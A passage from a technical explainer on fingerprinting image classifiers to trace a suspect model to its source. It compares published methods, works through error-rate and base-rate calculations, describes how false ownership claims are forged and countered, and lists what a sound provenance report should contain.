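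| AnaFP | CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.930 |
| ADV-TRA | CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 0.904 | 0.561 | 0.886 |
| ADV-TRA | CIFAR-100 | *IrisFP* | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.338 |
| IrisFP | CIFAR-100 | *IrisFP* | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
| IrisFP | Fashion-MNIST | *IrisFP* | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.816 |

On CIFAR-100, one paper found that ADV-TRA did well on adversarially trained copies but almost failed on distilled ones, and the other found the reverse. An AUC of 0.338 means that the adversarially trained copies usually matched the fingerprint less often than independent models did. Copies labelled "distillation" or "adversarial training" evidently vary widely in how hard they are to identify, depending on the settings. The scores of 0.927 and 0.596 therefore do not show that IrisFP has solved a problem that AnaFP could not.

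IrisFP also had an advantage over the older methods in its own comparison, because the nine modified copies used to choose its pictures included distilled and adversarially trained ones. Its pictures were already suited to those kinds of change. A copier who uses a method outside that set may be harder to catch.

### From one owner's claim to a pool of candidates

All of these designs except the method of Maho and colleagues test whether a suspect is a copy of one owner's model. An investigator with seven candidate models has to make a fingerprint for each and send all seven to the suspect. That takes 700 queries at 100 per candidate, or 1,400 with IrisFP.

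Making conferrable examples takes far more computing than running the queries. Seven candidates, each with 18 copies and 18 independent models, would require training 252 models. If the candidates have the same classes, they can share one set of 18 independent models, reducing the total to 144. Training that many models is manageable for small images like those in CIFAR-10. But InceptionV3 took two weeks to train on eight GPUs, so training 18 copies of it would occupy the same GPUs for about 36 weeks.

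She can also use the other candidates as independent models if none of them derives from the candidate she is fingerprinting. This reduces the number of models she has to train and favours pictures that distinguish the candidates, as identification requires. The remaining independent models can be public models for the same task.

The seven matching rates can't be compared directly, because independent models may match some candidates' fingerprints more often than others. Suppose independent models match candidate A's fingerprint 66% of the time on average and candidate B's 30%. If a suspect matches A's 70% of the time and B's 58%, B is the likelier source despite its lower score, because the suspect exceeds the average by 28 points for B and only four for A.

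She should therefore measure how independent models score on each fingerprint before she applies the earlier rules for thresholds and close runners-up. She also needs to know how real copies score, which she can measure by extracting some herself. If her copies of B match 85% of the time, a score of 58% is weak evidence even for B. Her copies should vary in architecture and training pictures, since both affected the matching rate in Lukas and colleagues' tests.

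Ordinary pictures avoid part of this problem. The investigator sends the suspect the same few hundred pictures whether she has three candidates or 30, and measures how far its answers are from each candidate's stored answers. The distances are then easier to compare, and adding a candidate requires no further queries to the suspect. To test this on extracted copies, she can extract some from a candidate and check whether their answers are closest to that candidate's.

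## How much a match proves

An investigator might use a match to support three claims: that the suspect resembles this candidate more than the others, that it derives from this candidate, or that the suspect's maker had no right to use the candidate. A fingerprint score measures resemblance directly. How well it supports derivation depends on the test's error rates, and it provides no evidence about whether the maker had permission.

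A match does not show whether the reuse was permitted. Public models exist to be reused, and most reuse is lawful. Wang and colleagues built the five-flower classifier by following Google's tutorial, so the correct match to InceptionV3 was not a sign of misuse. An owner who alleges misuse therefore needs other evidence, such as the licence terms or traces of a leak. An auditor looking for an inherited backdoor can ignore permission, because the fault is the same whether or not the reuse was permitted.

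A suspect can also match a candidate it does not derive from. Both may derive from a third model, or the candidate may derive from the suspect, and only dates or records can settle which came first. Similar training data can also produce a match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this for dataset inference, a test that looks for signs that a suspect learned from the owner's training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring independent model scored 90%, while the lowest-scoring real copy scored only 72.8%.

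### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose the test names a source. The chance that the name is right depends on how often the test errs and on how many suspects have their source in the pool to begin with:

chance that the named source is right = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of suspects whose source is in the pool. Among those suspects, s is the share for which the test names the right source. Among the rest, f is the share for which it names any candidate.

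The open-pool test by Chen and colleagues gives f = 10/54, or 18.5%, and their closed-pool test gives s = 126/126. Suppose only ten of 100 suspects have their source in the pool. At these rates, the test would match all ten to the right source, but it would also match 18.5% of the other 90, or about 16.7 suspects, to a wrong one. Only 10 of the 26.7 matches, or 37.5%, would be correct.

| Suspects whose source is in the pool | Chance that a named source is right |
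|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 1% | 5% |

The test is the same in every row. Rows near the top describe an investigator who already has good reason to suspect one of seven public models, and rows near the bottom describe an owner who scans thousands of unrelated services for copies of her model. Most of the owner's matches will be false.

With these error rates, when the test names a source, the odds that the true source is in the pool are multiplied by 1/0.185, or about 5.4. Odds of 1 to 9 become 5.4 to 9, which is again a probability of 37.5%. If controls showed that the test wrongly named a candidate only 1% of the time, the same starting odds would give a probability of 92%.

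These figures come from small, narrow samples. With ten errors in 54 trials, the true rate could plausibly lie between 10% and 31%, so the 37.5% could be as low as 26% or as high as 53%. Even these ranges are valid only if the trials were independent, but 18 of the suspects shared one source, GoogLeNet, and the 36 trained from scratch used only two architectures. Tests on transformers or a different mix of tasks might give quite different rates.

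The perfect score also needs careful reading, because it counts only how often the true source ranked first. Chen and colleagues don't say whether all 126 scores passed the threshold they used in the open pool. If a tenth of them had failed, the 37.5% would fall only to 35%, since misses affect it far less than false alarms do.

A test that produces no errors in a sample can still have a nonzero error rate. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which proposes an ownership test for language models, sensibly calculates an upper limit on the false-positive rate for each of its three base models, even though its controls produced no false positives on any of them. It then uses the highest of the three limits instead of pooling the results into 0 out of 300, because pooling would assume that all three models have the same rate.

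If an investigator tests her fingerprints on n independent, unrelated classifiers and none of them matches, the false-match rate is probably below roughly 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 classifiers and 1% for 300. With ten classifiers, she can rule out only rates above about 26%, slightly lower than the 30% the rule gives, because the rule overestimates the limit when n is small.

### Why published detection rates look so good

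These calculations need error rates that apply to the suspect, and published rates often don't. To study this, Godinot and colleagues divided every fingerprinting scheme into three parts. The query part selects the inputs, the representation part converts the answers into a form that can be compared, and the detection part determines whether two models are too alike. In the output Gini test, these are the fingerprint image, the Gini coefficient and the cut-off.

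Swapping parts between schemes produced about 100 new combinations. Many were worse than the originals, but IPGuard, which searches for pictures just across a decision boundary, identified about ten percentage points more copies when its search started from pictures that the source model misclassifies.

Their own baseline, the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), uses such pictures unaltered. It is named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. In its simplest form, AKH sends the suspect one picture that the source gets wrong and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong answer.

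An exact copy always fails this test. For any other model, Godinot and colleagues prove that the chance of being cleared by one picture is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

where δ is the share of all pictures on which the two models disagree, α is the source's accuracy and α′ is the suspect's. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of pictures, one picture clears the suspect at least half the time. A randomly chosen picture would clear it 15% of the time.

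This still doesn't give the investigator a general bound on false alarms. To get one, she would need to know how often unrelated models disagree with the source, and in theory two unrelated models could agree very often.

In experiments, AKH did about as well as far more complex schemes. The table shows the share of copies that each method caught with 100 queries, with its cut-off set to wrongly flag at most 5% of unrelated models.

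| Method | What it compares | Pruned copies | Copies trained on probabilities | Copies trained on labels | Adversarial variant of label extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Answers near the boundary | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | Changes in the answer when a picture is altered | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| Random pictures | Answers | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| SAC | Similarity of answers across all pairs of pictures | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
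| Zest | Parts of a picture that influence the answer | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| AKH | Answers to pictures that the source gets wrong | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

The table leaves out exact and fine-tuned copies, which every method caught. Including many of these easy copies in a benchmark raises every method's score and makes the methods look more alike. If eight in ten copies were exact or fine-tuned and the other two came from label extraction, IPGuard would catch 82% overall and SAC 92%, even though SAC catches about five times as many of the label-extraction copies.

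The choice of unrelated models matters just as much. Godinot and colleagues compared two benchmarks by measuring how often each pair of models disagreed on pictures the source got wrong. This measure clearly separated copies from unrelated models in SACBench, which came with the SAC method, but the two groups overlapped heavily in ModelReuse. SACBench therefore suits any method that relies on the source's mistakes, including SAC and AKH, so their strong scores on it may not hold on other benchmarks.

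Results don't always carry over from one test to another. *FIT-Print* tested SAC on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, where it wrongly flagged 39.6% of independent models and missed all 12 copies adapted by transfer learning. SAC had caught every such copy in the tests by Godinot and colleagues. In *FIT-Print*'s tests, IPGuard also flagged 30.6% of the independent models, although its inventors had found a wide gap between copies and unrelated classifiers. *FIT-Print*'s cut-offs may have been poorly suited to both methods, but an investigator who borrows a cut-off from a paper runs the same risk. Cut-offs don't explain every poor result, though. In a test with six ways of disguising a copy, *LiteGuard* reports an AUC of only 0.708 for IPGuard on CIFAR-100, and AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

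Even at a reliable 5% false-alarm rate, a match is weaker evidence for copies that are hard to detect. If one suspect in ten is a copy trained on labels and the rest are unrelated, a match by SAC is correct 57% of the time and a match by IPGuard 21% of the time.

### False claims of ownership

A person who wants to win a dispute can also create a false match deliberately, by preparing inputs on which unrelated models agree and presenting them as a fingerprint. This would take almost no effort with fingerprint pairs, because nearly any classifier gives two almost identical photographs the same label.

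Liu and colleagues studied the problem as a dispute between an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser submits a model, a set of pictures and the labels that a copy should give them. The judge also requires a dated commitment, a kind of sealed record that fixes the model and pictures before the suspect's model exists, so that the accuser can't tailor the pictures to that model. The judge then counts how often the suspect's model gives the expected labels and compares the result with a threshold.

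They attacked several schemes, including the conferrable examples described in the previous section. The dishonest accuser trains a few independent models, as an honest owner would, but searches for pictures on which these models repeat the source's mistake, which an honest owner would reject. Models she has never seen often make the same mistake.

The judge can set a low threshold at the highest score of any independent model, a high one at the lowest score of any extracted copy, or one in between at the average of both groups. For this fingerprint, the false claims scored above all three.

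| Suspect | Low threshold | Middle | High | Score of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

In the first two rows, the accuser and the suspect used different architectures and different training pictures. For Rekognition, the accuser knew neither. The accuser's own model also doesn't need to be very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the middle threshold against a suspect with 86.3% accuracy. Making the pictures took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, and training each of the ten independent models took another 18 minutes.

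The accuser's model and the suspect both give the expected labels, so the judge can discover the trick only by running the pictures on other models that he knows to be independent. If those also give the expected labels, the pictures prove nothing. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could learn to evade this check by making repeated claims and studying how the judge's models respond, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for them.

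The check also depends on the dated commitment. Without one, the accuser can query the suspect first and search for pictures that work only on that suspect. The judge's independent models then score low, so the claim looks sound. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a commitment when they wrote.

A better remedy is for the judge to make the fingerprint himself from the accuser's model, so that the accuser can't choose the pictures. This is practical because fingerprints can be made from the finished model alone, after a dispute arises. Similarly, if an investigator tests public models and publishes her method and settings, anyone can download the same weights, remake the fingerprints and repeat the test.

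Training a suspect to resist altered pictures also helps, but it makes the suspect less accurate. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5% and the suspect's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

Methods that compare answers without relying on mistakes have a related weakness. *FIT-Print* shows this with pictures altered to be so easy that independent models all answer correctly and confidently. Before the attack, independent dog-breed classifiers had an average ModelDiff distance of 0.131 from the source, and real copies 0.108. With the easy pictures, the independent models' distance fell to 0.093, closer than the copies. The attack worked less well against Zest, where independent flower classifiers were still farther from the source (0.098) than copies were (0.072). *SELF* (2025) shows a similar problem in language models, where specially chosen input tokens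 made one fingerprint of an unrelated model, Qwen1.5-7B, look much like that of Llama2-7B, though neither model had changed.

### A target fixed in advance

*FIT-Print* tries to prevent false claims by narrowing what counts as a fingerprint. Most schemes accept any set of answers as long as the source and the suspect agree. In *FIT-Print*, the owner must first choose a target, such as a 16-by-16 black-and-white logo (256 bits), and register it with a trusted third party. She then alters a set of pictures until her model's answers to them encode the target.

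In one version, each bit comes from a picture and its altered copy. The bit is 1 if the model's outputs for the two are similar enough and −1 if they aren't. The verifier reads the suspect's 256 bits the same way, counts how many differ from the logo, and accepts a match if the share that differ is at most a threshold τ.

If an unrelated model produced each bit like a fair coin toss, the chance of a false match would be

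Σ C(k, d) / 2^k, summed over d from 0 to τk

where k is the number of bits and C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of them are wrong. With eight bits and one error allowed, this is (1 + 8)/256, or 3.5%. With 256 bits and up to 80 errors, it is below one in a billion. *FIT-Print* uses this last setting, a threshold of 0.316.

Both versions of the method recognised all 48 copies in the tests, including extracted ones and ones adapted by transfer learning, and made no false match in 144 comparisons with independent models. Those comparisons involved only 48 different models, each tested against three sources that weren't its own, so they are weaker evidence than 144 separate models would be. When a dishonest owner optimised her pictures on independent models, no independent model fell below the threshold. Getting independent models to produce a particular logo is apparently harder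 than getting them to agree on something.

The one-in-a-billion figure deserves less trust than the experiments because it assumes that an independent model gets each bit right or wrong as if by a fair, independent coin toss. When the service returns full outputs, independent models get about half the bits wrong. When it returns only the top label, they get 36.9% wrong on average in one version of the method and 39.9% in the other, which is much nearer the threshold. If a model got each bit wrong independently with a probability of 36.9%, it would count as a match about 3.5% of the time. The experiments found no false matches with labels alone, but the formula can't explain that result.

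*FIT-Print* acknowledges that it has no formal proof that it resists false claims and that the trusted registrar doesn't yet exist. A registered target also can't show who had permission to use the model. It helps only owners who have registered a target, which leaves out most public models that an investigator would want to test today.

She can still apply the principle by recording her candidates, fingerprints, scoring rule and threshold in a dated file and giving a copy to someone else before she sends the first query. This prevents her from choosing the threshold after seeing the scores, but it doesn't prove that the fingerprints are good, as the dated false claims show.

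### What a sound report states

Suppose an investigator tests a flower-naming service that returns only labels, and one of her seven candidates, MobileNetV2, stands out. Someone else should be able to check her conclusion from the report alone, so she should include the following:

- The candidate pool, with the exact release of each model, and her reasons for thinking that the true source is or isn't among them.
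- Her access to the suspect and to each candidate, the number and dates of her queries, and what the service returned. If she had to guess how it resizes pictures, she should mention that too.
- The method for making the fingerprints, in enough detail for someone to remake them.
- The threshold, how she set it, and evidence that she fixed it before the first query.
- The scores of all seven candidates, so that readers can see how close the runner-up came.
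- The controls on the suspect itself, including its answers to ordinary photographs and to fingerprints of models that can't be the source.
- The results of the same fingerprints on classifiers known to be unrelated to the candidates, as counts. "None of 60" is more informative than "0%", because it shows that the rate could still be almost 5%.
- The results on known copies, including retrained ones.

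If she reports a probability that the source is in the pool, she should also give the probability she assumed before the test, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. If none of her 60 unrelated classifiers matched and nearly all her known copies did, 5% is a cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate. A match then raises a starting probability of 50% to 95%, and a starting probability of 10% to 69%.

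Her conclusion might then read: "The service's answers fit a classifier built on MobileNetV2 or a close relative of it, and don't fit the other six candidates. We did not examine whether the classifier's maker had permission."
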